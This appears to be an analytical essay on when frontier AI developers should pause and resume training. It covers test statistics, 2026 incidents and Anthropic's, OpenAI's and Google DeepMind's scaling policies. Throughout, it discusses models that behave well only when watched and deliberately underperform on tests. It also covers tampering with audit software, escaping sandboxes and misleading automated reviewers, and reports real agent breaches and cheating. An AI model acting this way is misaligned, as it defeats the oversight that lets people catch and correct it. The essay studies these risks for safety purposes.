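Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ clean trials, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence.

At 1,000 checked runs a day, 14 days without a failure show that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 4,700 runs. Sixty days lower that limit to 1 in 20,000, and 90 days to 1 in 30,000. The true rate may be far lower. But a widely used model might carry out a million runs a day, so the 14-day result is compatible with up to about 200 failures a day, and the 90-day result with up to about 33. That may be tolerable if each failure is a rude answer, but not if a single failure could sabotage the next model's training.

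Testers also miss some failures. If they notice only a third of the failures in the runs they check, 14,000 runs provide as much evidence as about 4,700 perfect checks, and the limit after 14 days rises to about 1 in 1,600. Runs on nearly identical tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of runs on varied tasks.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the same problem in software whose failure could have extremely serious consequences. It concludes that the required reliability was often at or beyond the limit of what was possible, and that showing the software was reliable enough was more often the obstacle than making it so. Developers of the most critical software usually did not rigorously demonstrate its reliability.

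Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the immediate reason for their original paper was a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to establish that. This would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines running side by side. Three years after the original paper, Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still thought it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in operation.

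A clean record is also a weak guide to the future. Suppose testers begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After $T$ clean days, the chance that the next $t$ days will also be clean, with the same number of runs a day, is approximately

$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

After 14 days without a failure, the chance of another 14 clean days is one half, and the chance of a clean year is 4 percent. After 90 clean days, the chance of a clean year is 20 percent. These figures rest on a pessimistic starting assumption, which gives very high failure rates as much weight as low ones. Testers who know that similar models have done well can reasonably expect better, but much of their confidence then comes from the similarity rather than from the 14 days.

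Even these conclusions hold only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If a model can recognise a test, as some models increasingly can, and behaves well only when it thinks people are watching, the rule of three applies only to runs it thinks are watched. A model that never misbehaves when it thinks it is watched and always misbehaves otherwise would pass every check, whether researchers ran 14,000 or 14 million, so a longer wait would make them more confident in the model without giving them any more protection.

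Testers learn more from a pause if the model sometimes mistakes a check for ordinary use. If it fails to recognise 10 percent of the checks, 14 days provide 1,400 informative runs, and testers can conclude that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 470 of the runs it believes are unwatched. After 90 days the limit is 1 in 3,000. If it fails to recognise only 1 percent, the 14-day limit is 1 in 47. Disguising the checks well enough that ten times as many go unrecognised therefore tightens the limit as much as waiting ten times as long. But testers can't easily count the checks that a model failed to recognise, since a model that hides its behaviour may also hide its suspicions.

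Testers could also record ordinary work and review it later, at least in the company's own offices, so the model would have no special test to detect. If the model had evidence that any run might be reviewed, it might behave well all the time. That would protect the company for as long as the reviews continued and the model predicted that misbehaviour would be caught, but the fault would remain. Reviewing ordinary work would also miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions, such as a chance to alter a successor's training data, if those conditions didn't arise in the 14 days.

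Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to recognize this if it were true. A model that behaved well only when watched would pass several weeks of tests, and those results would be an understandable reason to go on believing that it was safe.

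### How long faults took to surface in 2026

Real incidents give a rough idea of how long people need to notice a problem. OpenAI's models gained access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June 2026, and the company learned of it in August, one to three months later depending on the exact dates. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that went back to April. The disclosure came two to four months after the first breach, though the company may have known for some time before then.

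OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable source of the attack on Hugging Face only nine days after the attack began, and by then Hugging Face had announced the break-in. A victim who notices a break-in can greatly shorten this delay.

A 14-day period starting on the day of each incident would have given OpenAI time to identify the source of the Hugging Face attack, but it would have ended before the company learned of the Medicare incident. Ninety days would almost certainly have covered the Medicare delay and might have covered the Anthropic one. But Anthropic's waiting period starts when training ends, and a model may not reveal a fault until weeks later. The waiting period also restricts only capability research, so it wouldn't by itself have prevented incidents during tests.

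Three incidents are too few to give a reliable average. The known delays are also probably shorter than the true average, because anything that began in June 2026 and takes a year to surface is still unknown. All of these models left traces on other people's computers, but a model that has so far only been waiting for a better opportunity has left nothing to find.

This rough calculation assumes that a fault is equally likely to surface on each day and takes 90 days on average. The chance of finding it is 14 percent within 14 days, 49 percent within 60 days and 63 percent within 90 days, so extending a pause from 14 days to 60 helps much more than extending it from 60 to 90. A full year would reveal 98 percent of such faults. But if a better-hidden fault took five years on average to surface, a one-year pause would have only an 18 percent chance of revealing it. Unless the company also took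 the model out of use, the hypothetical twelve-month pause would need a 29 percent chance to lower the total risk.

These chances depend on how hard people look. A company that moved a hundred engineers to the search might find in weeks a fault it would otherwise discover by accident in months. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says that Anthropic used the time from its postponed pretraining run to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those were weaknesses in computers and software, so the number is little evidence about faults inside the models. But fixing them should leave a faulty model fewer ways to do harm, even if nobody finds the fault.

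### Catching up after a pause

Critics of pauses argue that much of the protection disappears when the pause ends. Developers keep getting chips and researchers keep having ideas during a pause, so a developer that resumes can quickly make up the lost progress. If it stays paused, its rivals can catch up and build the dangerous model instead. Carlsmith generally supports restraint but lists the build-up of progress during a pause among its possible harms, because society might have to adapt to a great deal of progress at once.

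In the table, a complete jump to the old trend raises the year's risk from 3.3 percent to 6.9 percent, which is close to the risk with no pause. The risk may be higher than that, because a jump skips the models in between. If a fault would have caused minor, noticeable trouble in one of them, the developer loses that warning.

How far progress jumps when a pause ends depends on what the pause covers. At the 9-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, six months of progress is a 3-fold increase, with chips and methods contributing equally. If the developer kept acquiring chips during a six-month pause but stopped improving its methods, it would resume with a jump of about 1.7-fold. In the invented example, half of the lost growth would return at once, and the year's risk would be 4.6 percent. Karnofsky's ideal pause, which also covered new methods and hardware production, would allow an even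 smaller jump. A single company's pause usually covers much less. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is continuing small-scale research while it delays its pretraining run, so the company will presumably have made some of the improvement in methods by the time the run begins.

Developers can also prevent the jump by applying thresholds again at each new level of capability, as Carlsmith recommends. A developer would then have to stop at the intermediate models and test them, even if it had the chips to go further. Amodei's proposed law could have a similar effect, because it would let the authorities block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes, however, that he suggests no specific values for these thresholds.

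Even if the developer catches up completely, its researchers may find and fix the fault before work resumes. In the six-month example with a full jump, a one-in-five chance of this would lower the year's risk from 6.9 percent to 5.8 percent. That is a small improvement for half a year's lost progress, so a developer that expects to jump back to the old trend should have good reason to think its researchers will find something.

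Rivals are a harder problem, because the developer doesn't control them. The 2.4 percent risk in the paused year covers only the developer's own models. If a rival trains an equally capable model with a similar fault, people are exposed to that one instead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because of this kind of competition, saying that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

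Mowshowitz reads this as an objection to the United States, or Anthropic, pausing while China continues, and he doesn't find it very strong. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the worry can be managed. Amodei argues that the United States has room for reasonable precautions, and he wants export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres alongside any domestic rules. Carlsmith calculates that, at recent rates of improvement in methods, a project with 1 percent of a paused leader's compute would need about four and a half years to catch up. Automated research could shorten that considerably. But these replies are about foreign rivals with fewer chips, so they do little to reassure a company whose main competitor is in the same city and has just as many chips.

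The objection matters less for a short wait. A rival gains at most two weeks on Anthropic from each 14-day waiting period, and probably less, since Anthropic's staff can keep working with older models. A 90-day wait gives researchers a much better chance of finding a fault, but rivals have more than six times as long to gain ground. A company acting alone would find that hard to accept for every new model. A law that made all frontier developers wait would remove most of the disadvantage within one country.

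## What allows development to resume

A law that made every frontier developer pause would also have to specify when the pause ends. People can start a pause because of what a model is able to do, without knowing its motives. But that ability can't also justify resuming, so they need another reason. The obvious reason is that the model has no harmful motives, but nobody knew that when the pause began.

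A developer can do without that knowledge only if its containment is very good. Adding containment to the earlier formula for the risk of catastrophe gives

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{able})\cdot P(\text{tries}\mid\text{able})\cdot P(\text{gets through}\mid\text{able and tries})$$

Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm, and the chance that its model is able to cause that harm rises to 80 percent at the threshold. The chance that the model tries, multiplied by the chance that containment fails, must then be no more than 1 in 800. A developer that knows nothing about the model's motives has to assume that it will try, so containment may fail at most once in 800 attempts. If the developer has good evidence that the chance of the model trying is below 2.5 percent, containment that fails one time in 20 is enough. Development could therefore resume without evidence about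 motives, but the containment this requires would be hard to achieve for an industry whose agents escaped their test environments more than once in 2026.

### Four ways to end a pause

| What ends the pause | What someone has to show | Does anyone have to know that the model is aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in place | That certain protections work | Not for misuse. For the model's own aims, only if the protections couldn't hold a hostile model |
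| An accepted safety case | That the system is safe enough for a stated use | It depends on which argument the developer makes |
| A research milestone | That people can do something they couldn't do before, such as catch most attempts at sabotage | No, but they may need to be able to find out |
| A fixed date | Nothing | No |

A fixed date, such as the end of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, is the easiest condition to check, but it allows development to resume even if no one has learned anything in the meantime.

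If a pause ends at a milestone, development at least can't resume without progress. Pachocki hasn't said what milestone would let developers pass his shared limit, though OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the criteria for the first limit focus on how well people can monitor models. Developers might agree, for example, to resume when their monitors catch 99 of 100 planted sabotage attempts. They wouldn't have to know that the model was aligned, only that they would probably notice if it acted in misaligned ways. But monitors that work on today's model may not work on the next one, so developers would have to repeat the test for each new model and pass it again.

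The safeguards condition is the most common in company policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and what counts as sufficient depends on the danger. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for going ahead, which included validating its safeguards and establishing "more evidence of alignment", so better security alone was not enough to end the hold.

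Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress could end the pause even if the model were no less dangerous.

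### When the danger is misuse

A developer can resume development after a pause at a misuse threshold without determining the model's goals. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing the weights. The developer would probably need restrictions that users can't reliably get around, or ways to quickly catch those who do, along with precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could help make novel weapons, the protections would also have to hold against well-funded teams.

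Developers can test protections such as filters on the model they already have. Suppose 200 skilled attackers each spend a week trying to get past the filters, and 6 of them get useful answers. The developer adds another filter and hires 200 new attackers, none of whom succeeds. By the rule of three, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of such attackers would get through, and can decide whether that is low enough to resume. A bonus for succeeding gives the attackers a reason to try hard, so this test avoids the problem of a model that hides its abilities during testing.

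One remaining assumption is that the model won't help users get past the filters. A misaligned model that wanted a user to succeed might do so, for instance by disguising its answer. A separate filter that checks every answer would probably catch some of this, and the worry is much smaller than with a model that has dangerous plans of its own.

### When the danger is the model

To resume development after pausing at a threshold for loss of control, a developer has to argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, is contained, or is trustworthy. The developer can also combine these arguments.

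Reaching the threshold weakens the argument that a model is safe because it can't cause serious harm, since the developer paused because the model could, or might be able to. A narrower argument can still hold. Anthropic suggests showing that models can't carry out *irreversible* sabotage, which it says would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. For example, a model might be able to put a flaw into its successor's training code but be unable to get it past review. The developer could test this by asking the model to hide flaws and counting how many the reviewers find. But a misaligned model that was good at hiding flaws would have a reason to do badly on the test deliberately. Each new model will probably also be better at hiding flaws, so this argument might justify one more step of development but probably not several.

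The argument from containment doesn't depend on whether the model is aligned. OpenAI relies heavily on containment during training because, as it writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access, in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). To test the sandboxes, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is sensible, but a misaligned model might not report a gap it found, so developers also need people to attack the sandboxes.

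A sandbox keeps a model from doing much harm, but also from doing much work. If the sandbox is good enough, developers can resume training after a halt without knowing the model's motives. It can hardly justify resuming wide use, because wide use means giving the model the access that the sandbox denied it. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access. A developer that resumed training could end up with a more capable model that it couldn't safely take out of the sandbox, and leaving that model unused would be expensive because the developer would already have paid for it.

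An argument that the model is trustworthy would justify both training and using it, but it depends on people's ability to detect faults. The evidence that a model doesn't deceive people is mostly that researchers have looked for deception and not found it, which doesn't rule out deception they missed. OpenAI doubts that even showing a very capable model to be trustworthy would be enough, arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* that a perfectly aligned AI could still be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

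### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. If a developer needs an accepted safety case to resume development, the pause lasts until it has one.

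On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They cover only reinforcement learning, and not the use of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI suggests that developers

- clean up training tasks that a model could exploit, and penalise models that try to cheat;
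- track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress;
- attack their own sandboxes with saved copies of models from frontier training runs;
- store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model had been used for, such as generating data or grading other models' work. That would help stop a fault from passing to later models, but only after someone had found it.

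OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would be far better than current practice but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if safeguards stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. He also worries about the habit of listing risks one by one. This is a particular problem for undetected faults, because people can list only the dangers they have thought of.

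Anthropic's recommendations have a similar structure. An earlier version of its policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explained how the company had reduced them. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that once models can automate AI research, a developer make a "strong argument" that they haven't acquired dangerous goals in training "or are otherwise unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". The second option lets a developer rely on containment if it can't establish what the models' goals are.

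If AI systems have manipulated the evidence by this stage, as Anthropic warns they may have, more testing doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is misaligned, and runs audits that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 10 percent of the time. One pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 2.4 percent, and three independent passes lower it to about 0.02 percent. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a misaligned model would have tampered with the software that runs every audit, and so would pass them all. One pass then leaves an 8.5 percent chance of misalignment, and either three passes or a hundred leave about 7 percent. The developer would learn more from one audit that people ran with their own tools on machines the model had never had access to.

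Someone also has to decide whether the argument is strong enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. When the policy requires an outside review, the reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the company doesn't promise to wait for their comments before its board considers the report.

### How good the evidence is now

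Developers want to use a model's written reasoning as evidence of its motives, but in November OpenAI said that models had become "increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable". Developers are therefore losing this evidence as their models approach the thresholds where they will need it most. Under its training guidelines, OpenAI tries to slow the loss by hiding the reasoning from automated graders, because a model penalized for writing down a bad intention might learn to keep the intention and stop writing it down.

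Behavioral tests still catch some faults. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The new model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes. Since alignment can get worse from one version to the next, a developer can't simply reuse an older model's safety case.

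Faults may be getting easier to repair once they are found. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten known alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, looked at the score and tried again.

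The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and a perfect score is 1, so a model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five tests, so neglecting any one test would sharply lower their result. Closing 50, 50 and 2 percent of the gap on three tests would give 17 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 34.

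For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced human researchers offered ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for all seven. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

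In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and raised its alignment score to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 percent.

These are impressive results, but the methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

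The results also provide little evidence about undetected faults. To leave room for improvement, Chen and colleagues used only models that scored below 0.9 on every safety test at the start. A model that successfully hid a fault would have scored well, so this rule would have excluded it. The researchers acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a test. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only during tasks that take days. If known faults take days to repair, the length of a pause should depend mostly on how long it takes to find unknown ones.

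Monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had just retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, but they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Work that helps before anyone finds a fault

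Supporters of pausing can reply that researchers can use the time well without finding a fault. Better security and containment limit the harm from any fault, including one that nobody suspects. In the three-part formula, a developer that lowers its containment failure rate from one in five to one in 20 cuts the risk to a quarter, whatever the model's goals.

Anthropic is using its current delay partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", aims that Rojas (2026) attributes to Amodei in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also checks how major new algorithms affect safety and monitorability before using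 them in training. This check seems particularly worthwhile because an algorithm that made models' reasoning harder to follow would remove evidence researchers need to end later pauses.

OpenAI's experience is a rough test of the reply. In August it paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks and expanded its monitoring. Staff now have to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. These measures didn't prevent the September escape, in which a model exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings. The halt that followed lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order.

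The August work may well have prevented other escapes, and containment at OpenAI is probably better than it was in July. But developers can fix only the weaknesses they find, and more capable models may find others. If a pause cuts the containment failure rate from 20 percent to 5 percent and each new generation of models doubles it, the rate returns to 20 percent after two generations. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

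Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, could do more to make a pause easier to end because it might reveal a model's motives. Anthropic plans to use it in alignment assessments and to test its auditing methods with adversarial exercises. In one such exercise, researchers could train faults into models and see whether auditors find them without knowing what to look for. If the auditors found 18 of 20, a clean audit would be fairly good evidence that a model had no similar fault, though a natural fault might be harder to find than any that researchers know how to plant. If they found only 5, a clean audit would be very weak evidence, and the developer shouldn't resume development based on one.

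## Whether developers stop when a threshold is reached

A plan to pause protects nobody if the developer decides not to stop, even if the plan has a good trigger and a sound condition for resuming. Most leading developers have written down what they will do at a threshold, and since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have both had reason to act on those plans. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023 and has since withdrawn its central promise.

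### How Anthropic's promise changed

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy divided models into levels of capability and matched each level with a set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place before a model reached that level.

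Anthropic kept this promise over the next 20 months but loosened several of the rules around it, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger protections when a model could copy itself and survive without human help. That ability would instead prompt more testing and faster work on preparing those protections. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May it decided that its ASL-3 security standard need not protect against employees who already had access to the systems that handle the model weights.

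Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes. For example, quarterly assessments had left its teams too little time to improve their methods, and it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. It also made some rules stricter, adding a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024. But the May change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. Even if the change was justified, outsiders have little reason to trust a standard that a company lowers a week before having to meet it.

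Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to contain the old promise. Section 6.2 set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready:

1. It would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers, using a weaker model for dangerous subjects, or moving the weights to an isolated network.
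2. If those measures weren't enough, it would withdraw the model from use and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
3. Until the security standard was in place, it would not train any model as capable as the restricted one. Staff would track the effective compute of each new model during pretraining and pause the run if it drew level.

Deleting a model that was expensive to train would be drastic, and Anthropic expected that it would "rarely be necessary". If several interim measures were equally safe, the company planned to choose the one that changed the least for customers.

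Anthropic could also end the pause in training once its security was good enough, even if its protections against misuse by customers weren't ready. This makes sense for a model that could help build weapons, because a model still in training has no customers and the main danger is theft. Better security would do little about a fault in the model's own aims, which the policy covered with a separate requirement. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company also had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

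Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped both the promise and the entry-level threshold. Anthropic's main reason was the argument against pausing alone. Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, if the company declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to pay for expensive protections or even pause, so it had an incentive to find that the model hadn't.

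Version 3.0 replaced the entry-level threshold with one for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year. A model would probably reach the old threshold much sooner than the new one. Anthropic therefore gave up a duty to argue fairly early that its models' aims were not a serious danger. The loss of that duty may matter more for undetected faults than the loss of the pause.

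Under the new policy, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

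### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke its promise. He credits the company with announcing the change in advance, but says that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it will make it harder for AI developers and governments to trust one another. Anthropic's own wording gives his argument considerable support. As late as May 2025, the company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Someone deciding whether to work there, or whether AI needed stricter laws, could reasonably have believed that commitment.

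Anthropic's defenders can point out that the promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. A footnote in the second version made the exception much broader. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections, and would then press the US government to act. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the old commitments to pause as implied, but others think they were stronger.

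The exception is a weaker defence than it looks, because Anthropic rewrote the rule before the exception applied. In the versions after 3.0, the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise by withdrawing its pause clause depends partly on whether a company can withdraw a promise to the public by giving notice. There is no clear case of Anthropic training or releasing a model in breach of the clause while it was in force. But a promise to stop at a future threshold is useful only when the company reaches that threshold. If the company can withdraw the promise before then, people who rely on it have much less protection than they think.

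Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three things Anthropic could have done: keep the promise, pause and fall behind; keep the promise and use the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot; or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, and were less troubled by the loss partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Their argument for candour is fair, but they concede much of the critics' case by accepting that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept its original promise.

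The incentive to grade leniently is a better argument for change, though not necessarily for dropping the pause. A company that grades its own models has this incentive whenever a result would have expensive consequences. Anthropic could have reduced it by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, while keeping the promise to stop if it had.

The effect on other companies is still uncertain. Eleven had adopted similar policies by early 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their promises without publishing more about their risks in return. In a follow-up on the details, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, so he thinks it depends mostly on trust in the company.

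### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to still be current in early December. In an appendix, the company makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
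|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors at that level are careful | Strong evidence that every one of them can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
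| A competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply in a close race if even one competitor is careless. If Anthropic has three competitors at the same level, and an independent 80 percent chance of having strong evidence that each one is careful, the chance of having such evidence about all three is 51 percent. With five competitors, it is 33 percent. The promise therefore becomes less likely to apply as more companies reach the frontier, even though more companies also means more chances for something to go wrong.

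Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Without that information it can continue, because both of its promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about other companies. Under version 2.2, by contrast, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was still below it.

In April 2026 the company made explicit that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. It has thereby told staff and shareholders that a voluntary pause is possible, though it has not promised to pause in those situations.

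The July revision also made the threshold for automated research harder to reach in one case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI brings it back to normal. AI has doubled the speed of research, but the threshold isn't met because overall progress hasn't sped up. Anthropic reasons that the trend might just continue in this case, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is a sensible way to look for runaway progress, but half of the developer's progress would still come from AI, which gives a misaligned model many chances to influence its successors.

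Anthropic may already have reached one of its thresholds. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company activated part of its policy shortly before it listed its shares. Techkoll's article is weak evidence because it is an AI-written summary and doesn't identify the part. METR found Anthropic's systems improving about twice as fast as a year earlier at well-defined tasks, but this doesn't show that the company reached its threshold for automated research, which uses a different comparison.

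Even if Anthropic crossed that threshold, the first promise probably wouldn't require it to delay. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, which would make it hard to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI has a firmer rule than Anthropic for models at its highest danger level, Critical. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI must halt work on any Critical model that lacks adequate safeguards, whether or not it has established what its competitors are doing. However, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk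 of severe harm.

The framework may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed to go beyond its existing approach and planned to combine its safeguards for training and deployment.

Google DeepMind keeps more discretion. Under its 2025 framework, the company makes a response plan when a model nears a threshold, and that plan may involve holding back deployment or further development until protections are adequate. The company has also written that how far it follows the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections.

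Anthropic's old promise to pause, the best known in the industry, was still in force in December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on their policies for halting development. None of them, including Anthropic, scored above 50 percent. A low score means that outsiders would struggle to tell when a company had broken its promise, though it doesn't prove that the company will refuse to stop.

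### What developers have actually stopped

The table lists the main decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic between May 2025 and November 2026. "Precaution" means that the company didn't attribute the decision to an incident, a failed test or a threshold.

| Date | Developer | What it stopped or restricted | For how long | What triggered the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Nothing. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | No halt | Capability |
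| July 2026 | OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Until it had secured each kind of work | Incident |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Work with Astra that didn't meet its stronger controls | Until each piece of work met them | Capability |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Incident and capability |
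| August 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Incident and capability |
| 1–3 September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra's advanced cyber features. It released the rest of the model | No end date given | Capability |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported | Alignment tests |
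| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Precaution |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date reported | Precaution |

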